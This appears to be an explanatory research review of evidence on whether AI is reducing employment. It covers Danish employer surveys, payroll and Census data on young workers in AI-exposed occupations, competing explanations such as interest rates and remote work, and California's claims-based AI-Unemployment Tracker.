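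Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), as summarized by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, list four problems with comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't. One is that firms choose whether to adopt, and another is poor measurement. In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) argue that survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the question is asked. If many firms counted as non-adopters actually use AI, the two groups will look too similar and the estimated effect will be too small. The comparison also hides an effect if firms without AI stop hiring because they expect to have it soon.

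The remaining problem is that firms affect one another. Suppose an adopter and its rival each have 100 employees. The adopter wins some of the rival's customers and hires five people, and the rival lets five go. Comparing the two firms would show the adopter ahead by ten jobs, although total employment hasn't changed.

### Employers that encourage AI use

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers to observe both their use of AI and their employers' policies. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered. They worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks and journalists. The researchers linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

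About 40% of workers had used a chatbot on the job even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots. Hosseini and Lichtinger's method would probably count most such workplaces as non-adopters. Employer initiatives nearly doubled the share of workers who had used one, and it reached 93% where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training.

This difference is useful because people who choose to use AI may be more ambitious or better paid to begin with. An employer's policy is less likely to depend on any one worker's prospects, so it can serve as an instrument:

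effect of using AI = (difference in outcomes between encouraged and other workers) ÷ (difference in the share who use AI)

Suppose encouragement raises the share of workers who use AI from 40% to 80%, and the earnings of encouraged workers grow 1% more than those of other workers. Encouragement changed the behavior of only 40% of workers, so the effect on them is 1% ÷ 0.4, or 2.5%.

In Denmark, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged it, but that gap existed before ChatGPT's release. After removing it, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average change of more than 2% two years after the release. The earnings result held when they used only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies. Hiring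 and employment growth were also similar at workplaces that encouraged AI and those that didn't, including for early-career workers.

Early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others. Either something else caused the decline, or AI affected hiring at all employers alike, perhaps because they all expected to need fewer beginners.

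An earlier version of the study followed workers to June 2024. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reported that version's effects as smaller than 1%. The 2026 version follows workers to December 2024 and has a looser limit of 2%. It also found that chatbot users had become more likely to change occupation. By the end of 2024, their working time in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The absence of an effect on earnings is more convincing because the method can detect changes of that size.

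Employers still chose whether to encourage AI, and those that did may have been doing better or worse for other reasons. The comparison of individual workers also leaves out anyone who had lost a job in one of the 11 occupations or never got one, because the 2024 survey covered only people who held such a job that June. Humlum and Vestergaard reduce this problem by also tracking everyone who worked at the surveyed workplaces, including people who had since left.

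One study argues that employers that adopted AI could hardly have harmed other workers if their own employment and pay didn't change. That reasoning works for rivals competing for the same customers or staff, but it fails for a New York bank whose own staff stayed the same size while its contractor in Texas shrank. The study's records end in December 2024, so it offers no evidence about AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

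### Technology that arrives city by city

The dates of automation are much clearer for telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, one local exchange after another. Feigenbaum and Gross used the differences in timing to study the effect on young women, who held most of the operator jobs.

Suppose city A automates its telephone exchange in 1925 and city B does so in 1935. Between 1920 and 1930, only A loses its operators, so B can be used to estimate what would have happened in A without automation. When B automates in 1935, A is not a clean comparison for it, because A may still be adjusting to its own loss ten years earlier. Good studies of staggered change therefore compare each place only with places that haven't switched yet or never will. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a method of this kind, based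 on when firms first advertised AI roles.

Feigenbaum and Gross found that automating telephone exchanges eliminated most operators' jobs but didn't lower employment among the young women who came after them, because clerical and service work grew enough to make up for the lost positions. Women who were already operators were more likely to have a lower-paid occupation or no job ten years later. Data on total employment of young women would not have shown these losses.

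The AT&T study's design works only if the order in which the company converted cities was unrelated to their job prospects, and it covers one occupation at one dominant employer. The bigger difficulty is finding a similar rollout today, because chatbots didn't arrive city by city. Driverless taxis are arriving that way, so the design suits taxi drivers much better than office clerks. For office work, the nearest equivalent is a large employer that gives AI tools to its branches at different times, but the employer would have to share the dates.

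### Losing access overnight

A sudden loss of access to AI can also reveal its effect. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks, while people in other European countries kept their access. The ban had nothing to do with the Italian job market, so it avoids the problem that firms choose when to adopt AI.

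Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose at the same time, so many people probably regained access, and the comparison was soon no longer between people with ChatGPT and people without it.

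The study of the four-week ChatGPT ban measured code rather than employment. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after adoption, so the ban would be far too short to show employment rising when AI is removed. Few employers would hire extra staff to cover an interruption they expected to end. Programmers who had reorganized their work around ChatGPT could also be worse off for a few days than if they had never had it, so the effect of losing the tool can't simply be reversed to estimate the effect of adopting it.

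### Using adoption abroad as an instrument

The import and robot studies used other rich countries to isolate the cause, and researchers have begun to do the same for AI. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) assigned each European firm the AI adoption rate of similar American firms. A staffing problem at a firm in Milan can't affect how many American firms use AI, so this method removes some of the influence of a firm's own reasons for adopting it. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment at the firms that used it.

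*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) builds a shift-share instrument for broad occupation groups in European countries:

predicted AI use = (occupation's exposure) × (average AI use in the rest of the country)

An occupation with an exposure score of 0.6 would have a predicted AI use of 0.24 in a country where 40% of workers use AI and 0.06 where 10% do. The study compares whether workers in these groups report that AI has removed or added tasks. Those reports could show that work is changing, but they don't measure job losses.

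An American researcher could similarly estimate each commuting zone's exposure to AI from its occupations before ChatGPT and the use of AI in each occupation in Europe. But this instrument would be harder to justify than the one used for imports. Rising Chinese exports to Denmark and Japan suggested that the cause was in China. AI software, however, reached the United States and Europe at about the same time, and so did higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Any of these could explain why an occupation declined in both places.

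Europe was also ahead of the United States in using robots, so its factories showed where the technology was going. But Bick and colleagues report that American workers are more likely than Europeans to use AI on the job. European firms may be copying what American firms already do, for the same business reasons. An instrument based on industries might also pick out the ones that rely on cloud computing and other software.

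### A design for American data

The most promising design would combine parts of these studies. It would compare employers in the same industry and commuting zone that began using AI at different times, and compare the hiring of younger and older workers within each employer.

Suppose one group of employers starts using AI in exposed occupations this year and a similar group does so two years later. Each group normally hires 100 people under 25 and 100 people over 30 a year.

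| Hires in the following year | Under 25 | Over 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that start now | 70 | 95 | −25 |
| Employers that start later | 90 | 95 | −5 |

Suppose that, for every 100 young people they used to hire, early adopters of AI now hire 25 fewer and later adopters hire 5 fewer. The estimated effect of AI is the difference, 20 fewer hires per 100. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of causes common to both groups, such as higher interest rates. Firms that choose AI may differ from firms that never do, so it also helps to compare early adopters with later ones, since both groups eventually chose it. The researcher would then repeat the analysis for whole zones, comparing them by how many of their workers had employers that used AI. If the losses were larger for zones than for the adopting firms alone, rivals and local suppliers had probably lost jobs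 too.

Some of the necessary data exists. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues link government surveys that ask firms about AI to W-2s, the forms on which employers report each worker's annual pay. Their first results, from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, show that exposed workers gained relative to others. They plan to add surveys from 2024 and 2025. ADP's payroll records include workers' ages and occupations, which W-2s lack, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't link them to data on which firms use AI because ADP removes the firms' identities.

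Researchers lack a dated record of how each workplace uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys don't provide one either, since they didn't record exactly when each worker started using AI. Such a record would give the month when AI took over or began to assist a kind of work, the occupation that used to do that work, and whether those people were employees or worked for a contractor. An insurer might report that AI began processing claims at its Des Moines office in March 2026, and that 40 clerks there and a contractor in Texas had previously done the work.

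The Census Bureau could collect this by adding a few questions to its existing business survey. If state earnings records included occupations, researchers could combine them with the survey answers to follow the 40 clerks and look for losses at the Texas contractor. If the contractor were in Manila, they would at least know that the work had been done abroad and wouldn't search for missing jobs in Iowa. The survey would also need to ask about plans to use AI, because employers that stopped hiring in anticipation of it would otherwise look unaffected.

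## What have detailed data shown since ChatGPT's release?

Researchers lack dated records of AI use at each workplace, so most studies of the period since November 2022 compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed. These studies have not found a large national job loss. Several have found that people in their early twenties are doing worse in exposed jobs, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

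### A gap among the youngest workers

Total employment in ADP's payroll records rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%, so job growth in exposed occupations as a whole slowed slightly at most.

The youngest workers did much worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In July 2025 the same calculation gave 15%.

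About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in exposed jobs in 2022, so the fall in those jobs would have cut the group's total employment by about 6% on its own. Growth in other jobs offset most of that, and the total fell by only 1.9%. This age group also makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the data. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%.

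The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from layoffs. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Pay has barely responded, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to compare occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI with those where they mostly work on tasks with its help. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 10 points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and less than 2 points lower for everyone older. Working on tasks with Claude's help was not associated with a decline among young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026)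 notes in its summary of the study that higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. The pattern is the most direct evidence in the payroll data that AI is involved, but these occupations differ in other ways too.

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in ADP's records. In the American Community Survey it fell only 2.2 points behind, and the margin of error includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23.1 points in one and 21.3 in the other. But in education, health and public administration, exposed jobs did worse than others in ADP's records and much better in the survey.

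Part of the disagreement may arise because the Census Bureau changed the population estimates behind the survey's 2024 figures. Counting respondents without those adjustments widens the survey's gap to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers that don't use ADP. The evidence for a gap in white-collar industries is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't support applying the 19% to the whole country.

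### Official records by state and industry

Government records show a similar decline. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to compare industries within each state, such as insurance in Iowa. In the most exposed fifth of these state-industry pairs, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. As in the ADP data, the main cause was a drop in hiring.

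This is the closest official equivalent to the commuting-zone studies of imports and robots. The records cover nearly all payroll jobs, rather than only those at one company's clients, and break them down by place, industry and age at once.

But a state is much larger than a commuting zone, and industries are not the same as occupations. Most of the highly exposed industries are also in a few sectors, so the comparison is probably more between industries than between places. Tucker found the link between exposure and weaker hiring in most sectors, which makes it less likely that trouble in one sector, such as technology, explains the result.

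The paper also shows that a common indicator, the hiring rate, can mislead. The rate is hires divided by employment, and it had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. Suppose a cell has 1,000 young workers and hires 400 a year, a rate of 40%. If it shrinks to 880 workers and hires 352, the rate is still 40%, but 48 fewer young people get a job there each year.

*The Bottom Rung*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a study that compared each local industry with the same industry in other states and found substantial gains in the local industries more exposed to AI. Oil and gas companies in Texas, for example, employ more coders and marketers than those in Oklahoma, so AI can affect more of their work. Comparing within an industry removes the effects of industry-wide changes, such as a fall in oil prices. But a local industry can grow while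 hiring fewer 22-year-olds, so this result doesn't contradict Tucker's.

### Longer searches for work

Fewer hires should also make it harder for unemployed people to find work. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving their jobs any faster.

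A standard approximation shows how this raises unemployment without extra layoffs:

unemployment rate ≈ s ÷ (s + f)

Here s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find work each month. If s is 1.2% and f is 30%, the unemployment rate is about 3.8%. If f falls to 24%, the rate rises to about 4.8%, and the average search lengthens from 3.3 months to 4.2. First-time weekly claims would not rise.

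Goldman Sachs found that people who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Payroll records that show steady employment in this age group would not show how hard it is for the minority who lose their jobs to find new ones.

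Two economists at the Richmond Fed tried to measure how much of the national slowdown in job finding comes from AI. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), they found a larger decline in occupations highly exposed to AI. The companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), divides the decline from July 2023 to March 2026 among groups of workers. Each group's contribution depends on how much its rate fell and on its share of the unemployed. For example, a five-point fall in a group that makes up 40% of the unemployed lowers the national rate by two points, twice as much as a ten-point fall in a group that makes up 10%.

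The rate of leaving unemployment fell most for workers with steady job histories in highly exposed occupations. But this group is a small share of the unemployed, and it accounts for at most about a third of the national decline. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. Before 2023, steady workers in exposed and less exposed occupations left unemployment at similar rates, except when personal computers spread in the early 2000s. The split is rough, because the exposure score dates from 2020, before modern language models, and the rate includes people who stop looking for work as well as people who find it.

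Not every analysis finds that unemployment rose more in exposed jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The difference from the Cleveland result may come from SIEPR's exposure score, or from measuring the rise in points rather than relative to the starting rate. Unemployment is usually lower in exposed occupations, so a smaller rise in points can be a larger relative increase. For example, a rise from 2% to 2.77% is a 39% increase, while a rise from 6% to 6.85% is a 14% increase.

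Recent graduates' unemployment has not jumped either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined household survey data for June to August 2026, reasoning that this might be the first summer when employers used AI widely enough to affect graduates. Recent graduates' unemployment was not unusually high compared with earlier summers and did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking, which raised the recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points.

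Unemployment can fall while graduates settle for worse jobs. The New York Fed's newest figures show a lower jobless rate for recent graduates, 5.2%, yet 42.5% of them held jobs that don't usually require a degree (*College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs*, 2026). Smith (2026) of the Dallas Fed concluded in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

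### Differences between places

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided ADP's records into four regions. The table shows employment of people aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Region | Change in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Gap with the least exposed fifth | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | −25.6 points | about ±8 |
| Northeast | −13% | −25.4 points | about ±11 |
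| South | −7% | −15.7 points | about ±9 |
| Midwest | −9% | −13.9 points | about ±10 |

Young workers exposed to AI fell behind in every region, so the gap isn't confined to Silicon Valley. It looks larger on the coasts, but the differences between regions are small enough that chance could explain them.

The researchers also grouped states by Anthropic's figures on Claude use. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest. This pattern is consistent with AI being the cause, but heavy-use states probably also have more technology firms and more remote work, and the usage figures come from a 2026 release, after most of the decline.

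AI use is also spreading outside the coastal technology centers. In a May 2026 survey, two-thirds of Texas firms reported using AI, up from 40% two years earlier (Smith 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*). A state that looked unaffected in 2024 could show effects by 2027.

None of these comparisons covers a local labor market, but *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares neighborhoods within one city. The study uses almost five million online job postings from 2018 to 2024. Five language models rated how exposed each occupation's tasks were to AI, and the researchers averaged the ratings of the jobs advertised in each neighborhood. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare how advertised wages changed after ChatGPT's release in neighborhoods that had high and low exposure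 in 2018.

After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages fell by about 13% for each standard deviation increase in a neighborhood's exposure. The estimate rose to about 14% when the researchers adjusted for a regulatory crackdown on technology firms, the pandemic and a property slump. To check whether chance could produce the result, they shuffled the exposure scores among neighborhoods 500 times, and only two shuffles gave a more extreme estimate. The estimated fall was 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

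The case for a causal effect is weaker than these checks suggest. Average wages in highly exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The test for earlier trends covers only 2020 and 2021, and its estimates are so imprecise that it could miss a substantial earlier decline. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the release date only roughly indicates when AI reached Beijing's employers.

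He and colleagues also tried a shift-share instrument based on each neighborhood's 2018 industries. It gave an effect nearly three times as large, but it failed the test for earlier trends, so it can't support the main result. Neighborhoods are also poor stand-ins for commuting zones because people commute across Beijing. A programmer who can't find work in one district will apply in the next, which spreads any loss across the city. The study also measures advertised pay, not jobs lost.

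### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues found that the trouble in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI caused it, most of it should have come afterward. They tracked their claims-based measure of unemployment risk by state and month from January 2015 to October 2025. The risk in exposed occupations is normally 20% to 80% lower than in others. That gap widened during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. It began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After the release, risk in exposed occupations leveled off.

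The timing matches the rise in interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began in March 2022. To test this, Frank and colleagues compared two explanations in one equation, which in simplified form is:

log(unemployment risk) = a × exposure × interest rate + b × exposure × (after ChatGPT) + other terms

When the model leaves out the interest rate, b is large and highly significant, so ChatGPT seems to have raised the risk in exposed jobs. Adding the interest rate makes b insignificant, and b then explains almost nothing, while the interest-rate term accounts for most of the lost advantage. A researcher who ignored interest rates would therefore mistake their effect for an effect of AI.

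Computing jobs in California, Washington and Alaska are an exception. Unemployment risk among computer and mathematical workers there rose after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing can't rule out AI in those states. One might look for AI's effects first in California and Washington, given their software industries, but not in Alaska. California's pattern is also hard to interpret because its claims reports have among the most missing occupations of any state.

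In Frank and colleagues' LinkedIn data, graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, but the gaps appeared months to a year before ChatGPT's release. In a separate test using university syllabi, graduates whose courses taught more of the skills that language models have found their first jobs faster after the release. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also had higher estimated starting pay. These results suggest that AI has not made their education worthless, though the analysis leaves out graduates who found no job within three years.

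The rise in unemployment risk began before ChatGPT's release, but that doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause. Frank and colleagues argue that language models improved continuously and that employers hire according to what they expect AI to do, so no single date separates the time before AI from the time after it. Employers could already have started cutting back by then. But the researchers say unemployment risk should then have kept rising as AI spread, and it didn't. They also considered GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that went on general sale in June 2022, but it can't explain why risk also rose among office staff, engineers and lawyers.

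### Interest rates after the peak

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet also question whether AI explains the loss of entry-level jobs. Google sells AI, but the interest-rate explanation they and others raise deserves an answer on its merits.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked and began to fall. If high rates had caused the gap, it should have stabilized or narrowed, unless the effect of rates on hiring lasts for years. Tucker tested the same explanation using unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that exposed industries were not especially sensitive to them. Such changes up to 2023 could account for at most a quarter of young workers' relative losses through mid-2025, and they could not explain the sudden drop in hiring.

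The two camps partly measure different people. Frank and colleagues count people receiving benefits, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count people with jobs, so a hiring freeze would show up only in the latter's payroll data.

The payroll data also show a decline before ChatGPT's release. At firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as the pandemic shut restaurants and hotels. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen by about 17 more points.

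| Period | Relative loss | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 to November 2022 | about 13 points | about 0.45 |
| November 2022 to June 2026 | about 17 points | about 0.40 |

The decline was therefore no faster after ChatGPT than before, and a skeptic can see it as one long decline that AI didn't start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first part only undid the pandemic boom. The decline should have stopped once exposed jobs were back to normal, but it continued for more than three years. AI is a plausible reason, but the payroll data can't distinguish it from any other lasting change that hurts young office workers.

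### Remote work

Remote work is one such change. Managers may find it harder to train beginners remotely and so prefer to hire people who already know the job. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, published by the New York Fed, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) found that unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. Among more experienced graduates, it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%.

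Researchers compared jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, with jobs that they can't, such as mechanical engineering. Young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point in the remote-capable jobs between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. In the other jobs, it rose relative to older workers' unemployment in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The researchers estimate that remote work explains 64% of the overall rise. The gap in remote-capable jobs opened with the pandemic, before generative AI was in wide use, and it remained when they compared jobs with the same exposure to AI.

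Records from one Fortune 500 company support the training explanation. Staff who sat near their colleagues got more feedback, and the youngest benefited most. The company hired fewer beginners while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams spread across locations. According to Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), researchers at the London School of Economics also found that remote work affects early-career hiring more clearly than AI does in data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fairlie and Wu's graduate data for summer 2026 also show some link with remote work.

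The 64% is a rough calculation, and it would include the effects of any other cause that hit the same jobs. Most jobs that can be done remotely are also exposed to AI, and only two of them fall in the least exposed fifth of occupations. To get around this overlap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that people can't easily do from home, including highly exposed ones such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in the exposed jobs here too, which remote work can't directly explain.

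The two explanations may also be connected. Research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. A company that already does its office work through documents and messages may find it easier to give some of it to software.

### The business cycle

A general hiring slowdown hurts young people most because they still need to be hired. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed in 2026, argue that the weak job market for young adults still reflects the business cycle.

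Under this explanation, a gap by AI exposure could appear even if AI had no effect. Suppose a warehouse hires people from age 18 and an accounting firm hires graduates at 22. If both stop hiring, some of the warehouse's 21-year-olds will still turn 22 each year and join its 22-to-25 age group. The accounting firm has no 21-year-olds, so its young group shrinks much faster. Accounting is more exposed to AI than warehouse work, so the comparison would make AI appear to be the cause.

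Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by looking at occupations that few graduates enter, where people in exposed and less exposed jobs start work at similar ages. Young workers in the exposed jobs still fell behind, and so did workers up to age 30. They found a similar pattern among people aged 18 to 21, although that sample is smaller. The age at which people start work therefore can't explain the whole gap. The Richmond Fed estimates that less exposed workers account for half of the fall in job finding, which suggests a general slowdown is happening at the same time.

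### What researchers agree on

Researchers on both sides accept that AI hasn't caused large national job losses so far. Payroll records, Census Bureau data and the Cleveland Fed's analysis also show that exposed workers' difficulties come mainly from reduced hiring. California may be a partial exception, because Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers there.

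Researchers also mostly agree that exposed jobs were losing ground before November 2022. Brynjolfsson et al. and Frank et al. both find this, and Tucker finds in some tests that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic. A simple comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT's release will therefore overstate AI's effect.

Researchers still disagree about why the youngest workers in exposed jobs kept falling further behind in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Emanuel and colleagues attribute most of the rise in graduate unemployment up to 2024 to remote work, but say AI may matter more from now on. The Danish and American studies of individual employers reached conflicting results and haven't settled the question.

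## How does an early-warning system for AI job losses work?

The people who run an early-warning system follow a few quickly published numbers and look for places or groups where workers exposed to AI start doing worse than others. They accept less certainty in return for speed, because by the time economists agree on why young workers in exposed jobs fell behind, their advice will come too late for many of those workers.

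California was the first state to build such a system from unemployment claims. The California AI-Unemployment Tracker, launched in June 2026, sorts claims by how exposed each claimant's last job was to AI. The California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research institute at the University of California, produces the tracker with the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) and updates it monthly.

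### From a claim to a chart

Suppose an insurer in San Jose lays off a clerk. She can apply for unemployment benefits of up to half her previous weekly pay, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. On the application she picks her occupation from a drop-down menu, and nobody verifies her choice.

The menu groups occupations more coarsely than the exposure ratings do. Hyman and colleagues, who designed the tracker, therefore gave each menu group an average score:

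score of group g = Σₖ (Lₖ ÷ L) × Eₖ

Lₖ is the number of Californians who worked in detailed occupation k in 2021, L is the number who worked in the whole group, and Eₖ is the occupation's exposure score.

This averaging hides some large differences. Everyone in "computing and account-recording occupations" gets a potential exposure score of 0.53, although the group includes insurance policy clerks, who score 0.83, and stock clerks, who score 0.18 and make up a fifth of its workers.

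The tracker then puts each claim into one of three exposure groups. Scores of 0.49 or more (the top quarter) are high, 0.12 to 0.48 (the middle half) are moderate, and anything lower (the bottom quarter) is low. At 0.53, the San Jose clerk counts as highly exposed, but so would a stock clerk who picked the same menu group. The tracker repeats the sorting with the first version of Anthropic's observed exposure measure.

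Finally, the researchers count the initial claims in each group every month and average the counts over three months. The average smooths out noise but delays the signal. If monthly claims jumped by 3,000 and stayed at that level, the average would rise by 1,000 in the first month and would not show the full increase until the third.

Users can break the counts down by region, industry, education, age, gender, and race or ethnicity. The 14 regions are the ones California uses to plan job training, and they don't match commuting zones. The "Bay Area" region in the findings covers San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties, while Oakland and the rest of the East Bay form another region. Claimants count in the region where they live, regardless of where they worked, according to California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*. A programmer who lived in Oakland and lost a job in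 San Francisco would count in the East Bay.

### What the claims show

Statewide, claims from highly exposed occupations had not surged by May 2026. Claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel before the pandemic and after ChatGPT's release. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019, but Hyman and colleagues do not consider the difference statistically significant. The overall trend was similar when they counted only the top 10%, 5% or 1% of scores as high, and when they used Anthropic's newer exposure measure.

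College graduates did worse than the state as a whole. Unemployment claims from people with a bachelor's degree who worked in occupations highly exposed to AI rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, then fell to about 16,000 by May 2026. Some of the 2023 jump was probably seasonal, because claims often peak in midsummer. Claims from graduates in more and less exposed occupations were also already moving differently before ChatGPT's release, which makes it harder to attribute the later gap to AI.

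In the Bay Area, highly exposed claims rose by more than 50% after the release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Claims also rose in the information and professional services industries. Hyman and colleagues measured the regional gap by setting claims in each region to 100 in November 2022 and subtracting:

gap in month t = (Bay Area index in month t) − (rest-of-California index in month t)

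If the indexes stood at 150 and 110, the gap would be 40 points. The researchers consider this comparison some of their strongest evidence because highly exposed claims in the two areas had not been drifting apart before the release. But with only one number per region per month, they can't calculate a margin of error. The gap also depends heavily on the starting month. If Bay Area claims were unusually low in November 2022, every later month would look worse than it was.

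The average AI exposure of people filing claims in the Bay Area started rising several months before ChatGPT's release and peaked in mid-2023. ChatGPT can't have caused the early rise, which was likely due to technology firms reversing their pandemic hiring. Hyman and colleagues think that explanation works less well for 2025 and 2026, when claims were still elevated, but they don't rule out other causes.

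The tracker also counts claims without dividing them by the number of people employed. Suppose a region has 100,000 exposed workers and 1%, or 1,000, file claims in a typical month. If exposed employment grows to 120,000 and the same 1% file, claims rise by 20% even though nobody's job has become less secure. A region that hired many programmers during the pandemic could therefore show more claims for years afterward.

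Later updates have shown no surge either. In October 2026, the three-month average of highly exposed claims was about 49,800, down 1.3% from September, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). By the observed measure, it fell 2.0% to about 64,500. Both changes were within the normal range. The figures are seasonally adjusted, which can turn a fall into a rise. In the September update, highly exposed claims rose slightly after adjustment, although the unadjusted average fell 4.4%. The November figures are due on December 17.

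### Testing the tracker on six layoffs

Hyman and colleagues tested whether claims data can detect AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned layoff dates from the employers' WARN notices and counted the claims from those employers in the weeks before and after.

Before the layoffs, about 100 people a week filed claims, consistent with normal turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks, with most of the increase among highly exposed workers. After adjusting for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks.

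This is good evidence that office workers exposed to AI claim benefits, which some people had doubted. It is weaker evidence that the tracker would raise an alarm by itself, because the researchers already knew which employers and weeks to examine. If a company laid off 1,000 highly exposed workers and 580 of them filed claims within ten weeks, the statewide three-month average would rise by about 190 claims, or 0.4%, which is less than it moves in an ordinary month.

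The test also can't show that the tracker distinguishes AI layoffs from others. A bank that closed an office because profits fell would produce the same jump in claims, from the same kinds of workers. The label "AI-driven" came from company statements and press coverage, which may exaggerate AI's role. According to the California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), no existing data set can definitively show whether AI caused a particular job loss.

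### Who the tracker misses

The largest gap is hiring that never happens. If the San Jose insurer stops replacing clerks who leave, nobody files an unemployment claim. The people it would have hired may not qualify for benefits, because California requires sufficient past earnings.

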